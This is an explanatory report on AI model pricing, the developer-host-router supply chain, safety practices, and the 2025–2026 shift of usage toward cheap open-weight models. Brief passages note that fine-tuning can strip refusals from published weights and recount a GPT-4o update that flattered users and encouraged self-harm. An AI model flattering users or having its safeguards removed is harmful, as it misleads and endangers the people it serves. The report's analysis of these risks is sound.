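# Price competition and the shift of AI usage toward developers with weaker safety practices

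## How AI models are sold and what safety practice means

Most companies that build products on large language models, the AI systems that read and write text, rent a model instead of training their own, and pay by the amount of text it processes. The strongest models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which also do the most to test their models for dangers and limit misuse. In 2025 and 2026, other developers, many of them Chinese, offered models that do much of the same work for a small fraction of the price, and some customers switched to them.

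Lindy, a San Francisco startup, makes an AI assistant that writes emails and manages calendars. In May and June 2026 it moved most of its traffic from Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini to V4 Flash, a model by the Chinese company DeepSeek. The cost of that work fell by about 90%, according to *Migrating from Claude to DeepSeek* by the Lindy engineer Škvorc. Far larger firms have made similar moves. AT&T cut its AI bill by 56% after shifting work from Claude to open models, with a 2% drop in measured quality, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, a newsletter on the software industry.

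Some people in the industry find this worrying. In Fortune's *Businesses turn to cheaper Chinese AI models* (2026), Snehal Antani, who runs the security company Horizon3.ai, warned that startups adopting such models risk exposing their code and their users' data to foreign surveillance, and overlook weaknesses in the models themselves. A broader form of the worry concerns safety in general: low prices may be drawing use away from the companies that put the most into safeguards, and AI use may be growing less safe as a result. That claim is a chain, and it needs every one of its links:

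1. Some developers' models cost far less than those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for work of similar quality.
2. Customers move work to the cheaper models, and price is what moves them.
3. The developers who gain the work do less to find and limit harm.
4. Customers do not value that difference enough to pay for it.
5. More harm follows than if the work had stayed put, either because the same work now runs with weaker safeguards or because the leading labs lose revenue that pays for safety work.

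Price competition may not shift usage to models with weaker safeguards, and such a shift may not cause harm. Customers may switch for reasons other than price. Pinterest, for example, credits the good performance of its open models to the freedom to train them further on its own data. Customers may also keep Claude for one task and try a cheaper model on another. A company that runs a cheap model for its customers may add good filters of its own. Weak safeguards may also do no harm in a model that drafts calendar invitations, since hardly anyone asks it for anything dangerous.

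### The supply chain

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses data from two large marketplaces for AI models to describe the trade as a supply chain. The chain starts with the *developer*, the organisation that trains a model. A *host* runs the model on its own servers and sells access to it over the internet. A *router* gives the customer a single connection to hundreds of models and passes each request to one of the hosts. The *customer* is usually a business that builds the model into a product for its own users. One company can fill several of these roles, as Google does by both training and hosting Gemini.

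Whether a company other than the developer can host a model depends mostly on who holds its weights, the numbers set during its training that it uses to turn a request into an answer. The developer of a *closed model* keeps the weights private, so customers can reach the model only through the developer or its licensed partners. Anthropic, for example, sells Claude directly and through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The developer of an *open-weight model* publishes the weights, so anyone with the hardware can download, run and change the model. Newspapers and engineers often call such models "open source", but the term is loose because most developers who publish weights keep the training code and data private, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than a hundred experts.

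Once a model's weights are public, other companies can host it and charge for its use. Demirer and colleagues counted 27 hosts in early 2025 and 90 by the end of that year, and more than 20 of them might sell the same model. They compete on price, sometimes with the developer. In August 2026 DeepSeek charged 14 cents per million units of input text for V4 Flash and 28 cents per million units of output. Doubleword, another host, has sold the same model for 9 and 18 cents. A developer can also leave hosting entirely to others, as OpenAI does with gpt-oss, its pair of open-weight models. OpenAI doesn't offer them in ChatGPT or through its paid service for programmers.

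In Lindy's case, the developer is DeepSeek and the host is a company called Atlas Cloud. The distinction matters for Antani's warning because a customer's data goes to whoever runs the model. The Decoder's *AI startup Lindy ditched Claude entirely for Deepseek* described Lindy's host as an American company with servers in the United States, so Lindy's emails do not go to China. Any flaws in the weights remain regardless of the host, and the host can add others. When Lindy's engineers tried the same model on several hosts, its scores differed. Škvorc guesses that some hosts were running compressed versions, which are cheaper to serve, or had faults in their software.

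OpenRouter, the leading router, can choose among a model's hosts by price or speed, and customers can name a backup model for when their first choice is unavailable. It charges a 5.5% fee when customers buy credit. A router's customers can switch developers by changing little more than a model name in their code, though checking that the new model does the job takes much longer. End users mostly don't choose the model. A Lindy user can ask for Claude, but otherwise gets whichever model Lindy has picked.

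### Tokens and bills

Hosts measure text in *tokens*, which are short strings of characters. OpenAI estimates that a token in English averages four characters, or three-quarters of a word, so a 300-word email is roughly 400 tokens. Hosts charge per million tokens, with a higher rate for output (what the model writes) than for input (what the customer sends).

Anthropic's *Pricing* page gives an example bill for a one-hour coding session on Claude Opus 5.5, one of its more expensive models. The session takes in 50,000 tokens at $4 per million and puts out 15,000 at $20 per million, which comes to 20 cents plus 30 cents. Anthropic adds 8 cents for the session's running time, for a total of 58 cents. Much of the input in such a session is repeated, because the model receives the earlier conversation again with each new request. Hosts store the repeated part and charge far less for it. If 40,000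 of the 50,000 input tokens are repeats, the bill drops to about 43 cents.

Many models also produce *reasoning tokens*, working notes written before the answer, which the customer pays for but often doesn't see. Two models with the same price per token can therefore cost quite different amounts for the same job if one writes longer notes.

Tokens are also the usual measure of a developer's success against its competitors. A developer's *usage share* is its share of the tokens in a sample, which can differ greatly from its share of spending. If half the tokens run on a model that costs a tenth as much per token as the models running the other half, the cheaper model has 50% of the usage but about 9% of the spending. If that model is open-weight and other companies host it, its developer may receive less than that 9%.

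### What safety practice consists of

*Safety practice* here means what a developer does to find and limit the harm its models could do. Much of it happens before release. Developers test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems, and they pay people to attack the model and look for failures. Developers now commonly publish the results in a document called a model card or system card.

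Some developers also publish a *safety framework*, which sets out how they will handle models that turn out to be dangerous. Its main tool is the if-then commitment. For example, if tests show that a model can give real help to a novice trying to build a chemical or biological weapon, the developer must tighten security and monitor use before going further. In 2025 these commitments led several companies to release new models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models had crossed such a threshold. After release, safety work consists of watching for misuse and reporting incidents.

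The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit and a panel of seven experts grade nine companies, breaks safety practice into a checklist of 37 items. These include whether outsiders test a model before its release, but also items that concern the company more than the model, such as whether staff who report a danger are protected from retaliation.

A good record on such a list is evidence of effort and openness, which is not quite the same as evidence that a model is safe, because learning how a model behaves requires testing it. Bengio and colleagues note that outsiders have done little to check whether companies follow their own frameworks. The panel behind the index also criticised the highest-graded companies, including Anthropic, for weakening earlier pledges to pause development if their models approached certain danger thresholds.

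### Safeguards in the model and safeguards around it

The protections come in two kinds. One is a *model-level safeguard*, which is part of the model's weights and is copied along with them. For example, a chatbot declines to write an email that pretends to be from a bank and asks for the reader's password, because its developer trained it to decline such requests.

If the same person tries forty different wordings, the company running the service may notice the pattern and close the account. This is a *system-level safeguard*, which is part of the service around the model. Other examples are filters that scan requests and replies, and checks on who is opening an account. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* explains that OpenAI uses both kinds of safeguard together. It trains its models to respond safely and runs separate programs that check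 what goes in and what comes out.

System-level safety practices can catch things that the model cannot. Bengio and colleagues describe a would-be car thief who asks in one conversation how to reach the ignition switch, and in another which wires to connect. Each question could come from a mechanic, so a model that processes one conversation at a time has little reason to refuse either. Only someone who can see the whole account can link the two questions.

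### What survives a download

When a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot apply its own system-level safeguards to the copies other people run, or see what people do with them. It can publish filters alongside the model, but users can leave them off. OpenAI wrote in the *gpt-oss model card* that businesses running the models may have to add their own safeguards to match those in its paid service.

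A developer that releases a model's weights also loses the ability to withdraw the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. After an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a closed model, flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the earlier version. It could not do the same with the larger gpt-oss model, whose weights people were downloading more than three million times a month.

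A downloaded model keeps the refusals it was trained to give, but they can be removed. Anyone with the weights can train the model further on new examples, a process called fine-tuning, and with enough examples can undo any refusal. People have already done this to thousands of open-weight text models. Most businesses don't want to, and Lindy gains nothing from an email assistant that will help with bomb-making. But Casper and colleagues also cite evidence that harmless fine-tuning, done for ordinary commercial reasons, can bring out harmful behaviour in models that were fairly safe. A firm that adapts a model to its own documents may weaken the refusals without meaning to.

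The most durable protection is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it and a user has to teach it from scratch. Bengio and colleagues report that this can resist harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training. It seems to work well for whole fields of knowledge, such as the biology relevant to weapons, but poorly for behaviours such as refusing rude or illegal requests. Results are mixed even for biology, since one attempt at filtering had little effect when researchers applied it to gpt-oss.

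When an ordinary business customer moves from a closed model to an open-weight one on another company's servers, the new model usually still refuses harmful requests. Filters and monitoring are present only if the new host or the customer supplies them.

### Four properties that overlap only in part

A developer can be Chinese, release open-weight models, charge low prices or have weak safety practices, and any one of these can be true without the others. People who discuss the shift often treat all four as a single property.

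Some open-weight models come from outside China. Thinking Machines, an American startup founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer, debuted in July 2026 with an open-weight model, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). A developer can publish weights and still be careful about safety. OpenAI has the second-best grade in the AI Safety Index, and before it released gpt-oss, it fine-tuned the models for harm to test how dangerous a malicious user could make them. Weak safety practices also occur outside China. The American company xAI and the French company Mistral both fail the index and rank below the Chinese developers Z.ai and Alibaba.

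Claude Haiku 5.5 is cheap but has none of the other three traits. It is a closed model from Anthropic, an American company with the highest grade in the index. It costs 10 cents per million input tokens and 50 cents per million output tokens for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. The tokens in the coding session described above would cost about 1.3 cents on Haiku and about 1.1 cents on V4 Flash at DeepSeek's August prices. Haiku may not do a given job as well, but a customer who wants a very cheap model can buy one from Anthropic.

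A model's nationality can be hard to determine because companies build on one another's weights. Thomson-1, a model from the information company Thomson Reuters, took over document-review work that used to run on Claude. According to Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026), Thomson-1 is derived from Qwen, an open-weight model by Alibaba. It is a *derivative model*, made by further training or compressing another developer's weights, and a count of Chinese models by brand name would miss it.

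Low grades and open weights still overlap considerably. All three Chinese developers in the index, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, have a grade of D- or lower and publish open weights.

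## How large the price gap is and where it comes from

Some models cost far less per token than others, but it is harder to establish whether they cost far less for the same work. The answer depends on how closely the compared models match and on whether one measures cost per token or per finished job.

### List prices

The table gives prices per million tokens and the price of the coding session from the previous section (50,000 tokens in, 15,000 out) before any discount for repeated input. The price of Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, comes from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page. The two OpenAI prices come from Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests and ranks models.

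| Band | Model | Weights | Input | Output | Coding session |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Claude Fable 5.2 | closed | $8 | $40 | $1.00 |
| Top | GPT-6 Astra | closed | $10 | $50 | $1.25 |
| Middle | Claude Opus 5.5 | closed | $4 | $20 | $0.50 |
| Middle | GPT-5.6 Sol | closed | $4 | $20 | $0.50 |
| Cheap | Claude Haiku 5.5 | closed | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.013 |
| Cheap | V4 Flash, sold by DeepSeek | open | $0.14 | $0.28 | $0.011 |
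| Cheap | V4 Flash, sold by Doubleword | open | $0.09 | $0.18 | $0.007 |

Within a band, the bills are within a factor of two of each other, but the gap between bands is much larger. The session costs about 45 times as much on Opus as on V4 Flash. A comparison that puts a Chinese model at a fiftieth of the price of Claude is therefore probably between a cheap-band model and a middle-band one. That comparison can be fair if either model would do the job. Lindy found V4 Flash good enough to replace Claude for writing emails, but the two might not be substitutes for a bank rebuilding its payment software.

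A closer but older comparison dates from early 2025, when DeepSeek began selling R1, a model that reasons before it answers, for 55 cents per million input tokens. OpenAI charged $15 for o1, its own reasoning model, so R1 was 96% cheaper, as Du (2026) points out in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*.

### From the price of a token to the price of a finished job

GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, the previous version of Fable, both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. They tied on Artificial Analysis's general test of ability, but Astra cost about 40% as much per task. They also tied on the company's coding test, where Astra cost about 60% as much because it used fewer tokens than any other coding agent tested. The cost per task can vary this much even for one model. Astra has several settings for how long it reasons, and Artificial Analysis puts the average task at 82 cents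 on the lowest setting and up to four times that on others.

The discount on repeated input also matters. On Fable 5.2 it cuts the price of a million tokens from $8 to 20 cents. If 95% of an agent's input is repeated, the average input price comes to about 59 cents, which is roughly four times V4 Flash's list price for input instead of 57 times. (Any discount DeepSeek gives on repeats would widen the gap again.)

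Promotions have the opposite effect. Some hosts offer open-weight models free, usually with a cap on requests, and developers sometimes launch a model at half price. A customer who switches during a promotion may find that the saving doesn't last.

List prices also leave out the cost of failed attempts. The next table starts with the list price of the coding session and ends with the cost of a successful one. The first two rows use real prices. The other three rely on invented assumptions: V4 Flash writes three times as many tokens as Opus, Opus fails one time in ten and V4 Flash three times in ten, and each failure wastes a minute of an employee's time at $60 an hour.

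| Step | Opus 5.5 | V4 Flash | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| List price | 50¢ | 1.1¢ | 45 |
| Opus discount on 40,000 repeated tokens | 35¢ | 1.1¢ | 31 |
| V4 Flash writes three times as much | 35¢ | 2.0¢ | 18 |
| Paying for failed attempts | 39¢ | 2.8¢ | 14 |
| Adding the employee's wasted minutes | 50¢ | 46¢ | 1.1 |

Even under assumptions that favour Opus, its token bill is far higher than the cheap model's, but the cost of employees' time can close the gap. The cheap model stays about 14 times cheaper when software can detect a failure by itself, for example by running a test, but it may save almost nothing when a person has to notice the failure. Actual savings are also smaller than list prices imply. Lindy saved 90% and AT&T saved 56%, while V4 Flash's list price is 98% lower than Opus's.

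### The 90% estimate

Pairs of models are easy to cherry-pick, so an average over many is a better guide. Demirer and colleagues produced one in December 2025. They scraped the prices and usage of several hundred models from OpenRouter's public pages and from older copies of those pages in the Internet Archive. They also had records from Microsoft's Azure cloud service of how much each business customer used each model, but the price estimate uses only the OpenRouter data.

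Demirer and colleagues measured ability with Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines eight tests in subjects such as science, mathematics and coding. Across 152 models, they regressed the logarithm of input price on a model's score, whether its weights are open, whether it reasons, and how much text it accepts at once, adjusting for its age and developer. The coefficient on open weights was −2.00, which means an open-weight model costs about 13% (e^−2.00) as much as a closed model with the same score, a discount of 87%. Without the adjustments for age and developer, the discount is about 91%. The coefficient's standard error is 0.46, so the data are compatible with discounts from roughly 67% to 95%. The version published in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2026, which uses only OpenRouter data, also puts the discount at about 90%.

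Because the estimate adjusts for developer, the 87% figure comes only from the few developers that sell both open and closed models. Something like the same discount therefore exists between a single company's open and closed models, which makes it hard to attribute the whole gap to Chinese developers or to companies that spend little on safety.

The estimate has weaknesses. It compares prices per token, so it ignores how many tokens each model needs, and it leaves out discounts on repeated input. Test scores may also miss things customers care about, which the paper offers as one explanation for why closed models kept most of the usage despite their higher prices. OpenRouter's customers are mostly startups and app makers, and nearly half their tokens go to programming. The 90% figure is also an average over widely varying prices. At almost any test score, the most expensive model costs up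 to a hundred times as much as the cheapest.

MIT Sloan reports an estimate that customers could save about $25 billion a year, in a market of a little over $35 billion, by moving to open models wherever these can do the job. The estimate leaves out the cost of switching.

### How fast prices fall

Du collected 62 milestone prices from 2020 to 2026, sorted them into three tiers by input price, and fitted an exponential decline to each tier. Prices halved every 1.10 years for models under 50 cents per million tokens and every 1.55 years for those between 50 cents and $5. For flagship models, above $5, the curve explained only 3% of the variation, so there was no meaningful trend. The estimates are rough because the curves fit poorly even in the cheaper tiers, and Du uses GPT-4, at $30, both as an example of a flagship and as the starting point of the middle tier's decline.

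Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found a much faster fall in price by holding ability fixed. Working for the research group Epoch AI, they calculated the lowest price of reaching a given score on each of five benchmarks at different dates. That price fell 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, while Du's cheapest tier took a year to fall 47%. The fall is fastest, at 75-fold a year, just after a level of ability first appears, and slows to about fivefold a year two years later. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna could do so for 0.04 cents a question.

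If the price of a given level of ability falls 13-fold a year, a tenfold price gap equals about eleven months of decline. A customer who is happy with last year's ability can therefore get a tenfold discount by waiting. The cheap model can be a closed one from a leading lab, as Luna is.

Falling token prices have not necessarily lowered costs for customers who always buy the newest model. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) analyzed 21,024 posted prices and found that the price of a given model fell by about 10% a year, and the price adjusted for quality by about 52%. But it found no fall in the price of a completed task, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the cost of running the most advanced models rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Zhu's quality-adjusted estimate also depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks.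 Dropping those whose questions may have leaked into training data changed the estimated yearly fall by two-thirds.

### The US government's finding

In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones and found that DeepSeek had no cost advantage. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that one of the American models cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek V3.1 to reach a similar level across 13 benchmarks. It also reports much weaker safety results for DeepSeek.

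This is consistent with the 90% figure. The evaluators compared the cost of reaching a given level of performance, and the four American models included the cheap GPT-5-mini and the open-weight gpt-oss. Open models can be cheaper on average even when a particular American model costs less than a particular Chinese one.

The 35% figure is out of date, since DeepSeek has moved on to V4 and OpenAI and Anthropic have replaced most of the models tested. At least some customers, including Lindy, do save money with DeepSeek in 2026. But a cheap American model can still match a cheap Chinese one on cost. Haiku and V4 Flash are so close in list price that whichever needs fewer tokens for a job will probably be cheaper.

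### Where the gap comes from

Hosts compete on price to sell models with published weights. On 26 August 2026 Z.ai put its model GLM 5.3 Flash on OpenRouter at half price and published the weights. A day later 12 other hosts were selling it. By mid-September there were 26, eight of them cheaper than Z.ai, and Z.ai's share of the model's tokens on OpenRouter had dropped from 88% to 22%. These figures come from a report by Epoch AI, which 张 summarises in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*. Epoch AI also estimates that DeepSeek receives only about 8% of what customers spend on its models. Closed models don't face this kind of competition, because the contracts between a developer and its licensed hosts keep prices nearly uniform.

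Hosts account for only part of the gap. Doubleword undercuts DeepSeek by about a third, but DeepSeek's own price was already very low. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) studied a Chinese service that passes requests to many hosts, and found that list prices tend to cluster around the developer's official price. Choosing among hosts would have cut the bill for one of Alibaba's Qwen models by 38%, which is far less than 90%.

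**Smaller and more efficient models.** A host's costs depend largely on how much computation each token takes. For models that use all their parameters on every token, prices rise roughly in line with the number of parameters, and *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026) uses this relationship to estimate running costs. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, a design called mixture of experts. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token, which cuts the computation about 18-fold. Li and colleagues found that models with similar numbers of active parameters sell at quite different prices, so size is an imperfect guide to price.

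Chinese developers also seem to spend less on training. Du compares the $340 million training cost of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 with $5.4 million for DeepSeek-V3, a 63-fold difference, and finds that the gap comes from using less computation, not cheaper computation. That pair is extreme, but Li (2026), in *China's AI models are closing the gap with overseas rivals*, suggests that leading Chinese models cost about a tenth as much to train. Across 18 models, Du finds that a 1% higher training cost went with a 0.43% higher price. If that relationship held, a model that cost a tenth as much to train would be expected to have a price about 63% lower, but with so few models the relationship is barely distinguishable from chance.

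**Lower margins.** Z.ai keeps about 25% of its revenue from selling access to its models after paying to run them. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek keeps 70% to 80% on its V4 models. If that is right, running V4 Flash costs DeepSeek around 3 or 4 cents per million input tokens, and its low price reflects low costs. Margins alone can't explain a very large price gap. A developer that keeps 75% of its revenue charges four times its running costs, so a rival with the same running costs and no margin would charge a quarter as much. For margins alone to produce a tenfold gap, the more expensive developer would need to keep 90%.

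These margins exclude training and salaries, much of which investors pay for. According to China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue Despite Growing User Base* (2026), investors value DeepSeek at 163 times its annual revenue and Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi, at about 50 times, compared with 34 for OpenAI and 21 for Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic also depend on investors' money. Giving away weights is another kind of subsidy. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) estimates that the immediate benefits cover less than half the costs, so developers must be doing it for longer-term gains.

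Those gains may be needed soon. In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3 under a licence that requires large hosts to sign a commercial deal, and it was reportedly seeking up to 30% of the revenue from the big American cloud companies. Dina (2026) reports in *China's open AI models may start charging, Goldman says* that Goldman Sachs expects other Chinese labs could start charging hosts as well. If hosts paid 30% and raised prices to keep the same income, their prices would go up 43%, and a tenfold price gap would shrink to sevenfold.

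Distillation is training a model to reproduce a stronger model's answers to a very large number of prompts. It saves on research and on writing training examples, and it can make a small model good enough for work that used to need a larger one, which lowers the cost of every token. It does not reduce the cost of running a model of a given size. Developers commonly distill their own large models into cheaper ones. Distilling a competitor's model gives a developer some of the benefit of the competitor's research without paying for it, and Anthropic tries to prevent this. According to Finout, which sells cost-tracking software, Claude Fable 5 has a classifier that looks for distillation attempts. How much of the price gap distillation explains is unknown, because developers that distill competitors' models have a strong reason not to disclose it.

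### How much of the price could be safety work

The cost of safety work comes mainly from paying people to test models and build safeguards, and from the computing power that the filters around a model, known as classifiers, use every time someone uses it.

Anthropic sold Claude Fable 5 with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and distillation, and Claude Mythos 5 with safeguards lifted, at the same prices of $10 and $50. Customers therefore paid no visible premium for the classifiers. Anthropic may have absorbed their cost, though, so the equal prices are only weak evidence of what it spends on them.

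The leading labs don't itemise their safety spending, so this estimate relies on assumptions that are meant to be high. If classifiers add 25% to the computing needed for each answer, and computing takes half of revenue, then classifiers account for a fifth of the computing bill, or a tenth of the price. If Anthropic also employs 2,000 people on safety at $1 million each, that adds $2 billion, about 3% of its annual revenue of roughly $65 billion. Together, classifiers and safety staff would make up 13% of the price. Without them, Opus would cost about $3.50 per million input tokens instead of $4, compared with 14 cents for V4 Flash. A tenfold price gap would shrink to 8.7-fold, and would still be more than sevenfold if both assumptions were doubled.

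Safety measures can also burden customers in ways other than price. Fable 5.2 retains data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring. Weaker models answer many of the biology and cybersecurity questions that its safeguards flag, and researchers with legitimate work in those fields have to apply for fuller access. For a few customers, these restrictions may matter more than the price.

A leading lab's models would remain far more expensive than the cheap open-weight models even if the lab scrapped all its safety work. Safety would have to make up 90% of the price to explain all of a tenfold gap, which at Anthropic would be more than $58 billion a year.

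## How much usage has moved to cheaper developers

Nobody can see all AI use, and each published figure covers only one company's customers. On OpenRouter, Chinese models process more than half of all tokens. On a similar router run by the software company Vercel, Anthropic received 65% of customer spending in July 2026. These figures can both be true because the two companies have different customers, and one figure measures tokens while the other measures spending.

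### OpenRouter's record

OpenRouter has the longest public record. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed about 100 trillion tokens that passed through it, focusing on November 2024 to November 2025. They work for OpenRouter and for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in it. Their logs showed which model handled each request, how many tokens it used and the customer's billing country, but they could not read the requests themselves.

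In late 2024, Chinese open-weight models processed as little as 1.2% of weekly tokens. They averaged 13% over the following year and reached nearly 30% in some weeks. Open-weight models from other countries averaged 13.7%, and closed models from outside China averaged 70%. DeepSeek led the open-weight developers with 14.4 trillion tokens, more than Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama combined.

The Chinese share grew much further in 2026. In July, according to Axios, open-weight models from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai held the top five places in OpenRouter's weekly ranking. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that in late November Chinese models led American ones for the thirtieth week in a row, so the lead began around the start of May. The September row below comes from Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume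 on OpenRouter* (2026), and the October row comes from *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times.

| Week in 2026 | All tokens (trillions) | Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7–13 September | 127 | 61.2 (48%) | 21.8 (17%) |
| 5–11 October | 172 | 86.7 (50%) | 19.0 (11%) |
| 16–22 November | 210 | 111.2 (53%) | 19.2 (9%) |

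The percentages are minimums because OpenRouter's weekly chart names only the nine most-used models and groups the rest as "Others". The country totals for November cover only those nine, and the earlier rows probably do too. In the November week, 38% of tokens ran on other models. Those tokens are in neither column but count toward the total, and excluding them from the total would raise the Chinese share from 53% to 85%.

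DeepSeek accounts for most of the Chinese total. Two versions of its V4.1 Flash, the successor to the model Lindy adopted, processed 80.5 trillion tokens in the November week, or 38% of all tokens on the platform.

More than half of OpenRouter's use in the 2025 study came from accounts billed outside the United States, so some of the growth may come from customers who never bought much from an American lab. Separate figures for US companies avoid that problem. According to Quartz's summary of a CNBC report, these companies sent 4.5% of their OpenRouter tokens to Chinese models in the first half of 2025. From 8 February 2026 until the report appeared that summer, the share was above 30% every week and peaked at 46%. These are the best figures for customers who might otherwise buy from American labs, but they cover only companies that chose to use a router.

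Growth multiples warrant more caution than the shares themselves. Sacra's *Chinese models drive OpenRouter growth* reports that Chinese developers' share of the platform rose from about 2% in mid-2025 to more than 50%, a 25-fold increase. The 2% figure is hard to reconcile with their average share of 13% over the year to November 2025, even allowing for strong growth in the second half.

### Why OpenRouter is a poor sample

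OpenRouter probably carries 1% or 2% of the market by value. Sacra puts OpenRouter's revenue at $140 million a year and its cut at roughly 5% of what customers spend, which implies that customers spend about $2.8 billion a year through it. Anthropic alone takes in roughly $65 billion.

Its data exclude consumer apps, models bought directly from a developer or through a cloud platform, and models that companies run on their own machines. These gaps bias the figures in both directions. Leaving out an insurer that buys Claude through Amazon understates use of the leading labs' models, but open-weight use is also undercounted when a bank runs Qwen on its own servers. Aubakirova and colleagues think the missing self-hosted use matters most for small models, because companies run those themselves most often.

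OpenRouter's customers are also unusual. Its main attraction is the ease of switching models and comparing prices, so it draws people who want to do both. A company that has settled on one model and signed a contract for it has little reason to use OpenRouter.

Free offers distort the rankings further. In late October 2026, a free version of MiniMax's M3.1 Flash ranked fourth on OpenRouter with 12.6 trillion tokens in a week. By early December the free version had left the top ten, and the ordinary version processed 4.6 trillion, according to OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings*. An independent tracker, *OSS models decisively overtook Proprietary models in market share*, leaves out a Xiaomi model for two weeks in March and April because Xiaomi was giving it away. American developers also benefit from free offers. *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (陈, 2026)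 lists Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra as one of the three American models in the November total, and OpenRouter's rankings show that model as free.

A few heavy applications can also move the totals. JanitorAI, a site where people chat with fictional characters, is the largest app listed in OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings*. In the 2025 study, roleplay made up more than half of all open-weight tokens and about a third of the open-weight tokens on Chinese models. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that open models suit roleplay partly because their content filters are looser, so weak safeguards attracted some of these customers. Usage also varies widely from week to week. Around the start of December, DeepSeek's leading model lost 28% of its tokens in a week, a drop of some 30 trillion, which is more than the three American models in the November top nine processed combined.

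Token counts also overstate some kinds of work. By late 2025 the average request on OpenRouter had more than 6,000 tokens of input and about 400 of output, so a token count mostly measures how much text customers send. Coding agents inflate the count further by sending the same input repeatedly. Counting requests weights different kinds of work more evenly. In the week beginning 19 October 2026, five Chinese developers handled a combined 46% of requests, while OpenAI and Anthropic together handled 24%.

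OpenRouter has mixed incentives. It takes a percentage of spending, so it earns less per token when customers move to cheap models, but it gains when businesses believe they need access to many models instead of a contract with one. Chinese state media have a simpler interest in the weekly ranking. Chu presents OpenRouter's 172 trillion tokens as the amount that AI models processed "worldwide", but Yicai Global, also a Chinese outlet, warns that the data do not represent global market share.

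### Business platforms

Vercel, which hosts websites and web applications, runs AI Gateway, a router for software that customers already use. Its traffic should therefore contain fewer experiments than OpenRouter's. Vercel publishes shares of tokens and of spending each month. The table's figures up to July come from Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) and *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026), and its August figures come from Vaughan-Nichols's *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (2026).

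| Month in 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | under 4% |
| June | 29% | under 4% |
| July | 36% | 8.6% |
| August | 56% | 14% |

In mid-October, heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026) reported that the token share had passed 70% for the first time, a sixfold rise in about half a year. The platform's customers run working products.

At least through July, Vercel counted only DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai, all Chinese developers, as open-weight. It left out OpenAI's gpt-oss, Meta's Llama and Nvidia's Nemotron, so the July figure somewhat understates total open-weight use. Vercel also values each request at the developer's list price, so the true spending shares will differ if large customers get discounts on Claude or buy open-weight models from hosts that charge less than the developer.

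Vercel's figures also come from only one gateway, and Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* warns against treating them as overall market share. The analysis still considers the speed of the increase important because customers are adopting the same models on other hosts and developer platforms.

Other gateways seem to send a larger share of their traffic to the leading labs. Kong sells software that large companies use to manage their employees' and products' calls to AI models. Its chief executive, Augusto Marietti, says in an interview quoted in Sacra's *Anthropic Leads Multi-Model Enterprise Stacks* that Anthropic is "clearly ahead of everyone" in Kong's traffic, but he gives no numbers. He also told Axios in July that open-weight use had surged over the previous quarter. Databricks, a data company, publishes usage shares from thousands of enterprises,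 and counts Llama, gpt-oss and Google's Gemma as open-weight alongside the Chinese models. Its charts name only three open-weight developers, all Chinese: DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai (under its older name, Zhipu). They group the others together, which suggests that Chinese models lead the open-weight traffic there too.

All of these companies gain if customers use several models, because a business that buys everything from Anthropic doesn't need a router. Sacra's *OpenRouter pivoting to brokerage economics* lists Vercel, Databricks and the payments company Ramp as operators of routers, and Ramp advertises that its own cuts AI costs by more than 25%. This incentive affects which figures the companies publish and what they put in the headline, but it doesn't mean that they falsify the figures.

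### A majority of tokens and a minority of spending

Vercel's August figures show how far apart the two shares can be. Suppose the gateway processed 100 million tokens for $100. (The real totals are vastly larger, but only the proportions matter.)

| | Tokens | Spending | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | 56 million | $14 | $0.25 |
| Closed models | 44 million | $86 | $1.95 |
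| All | 100 million | $100 | $1.00 |

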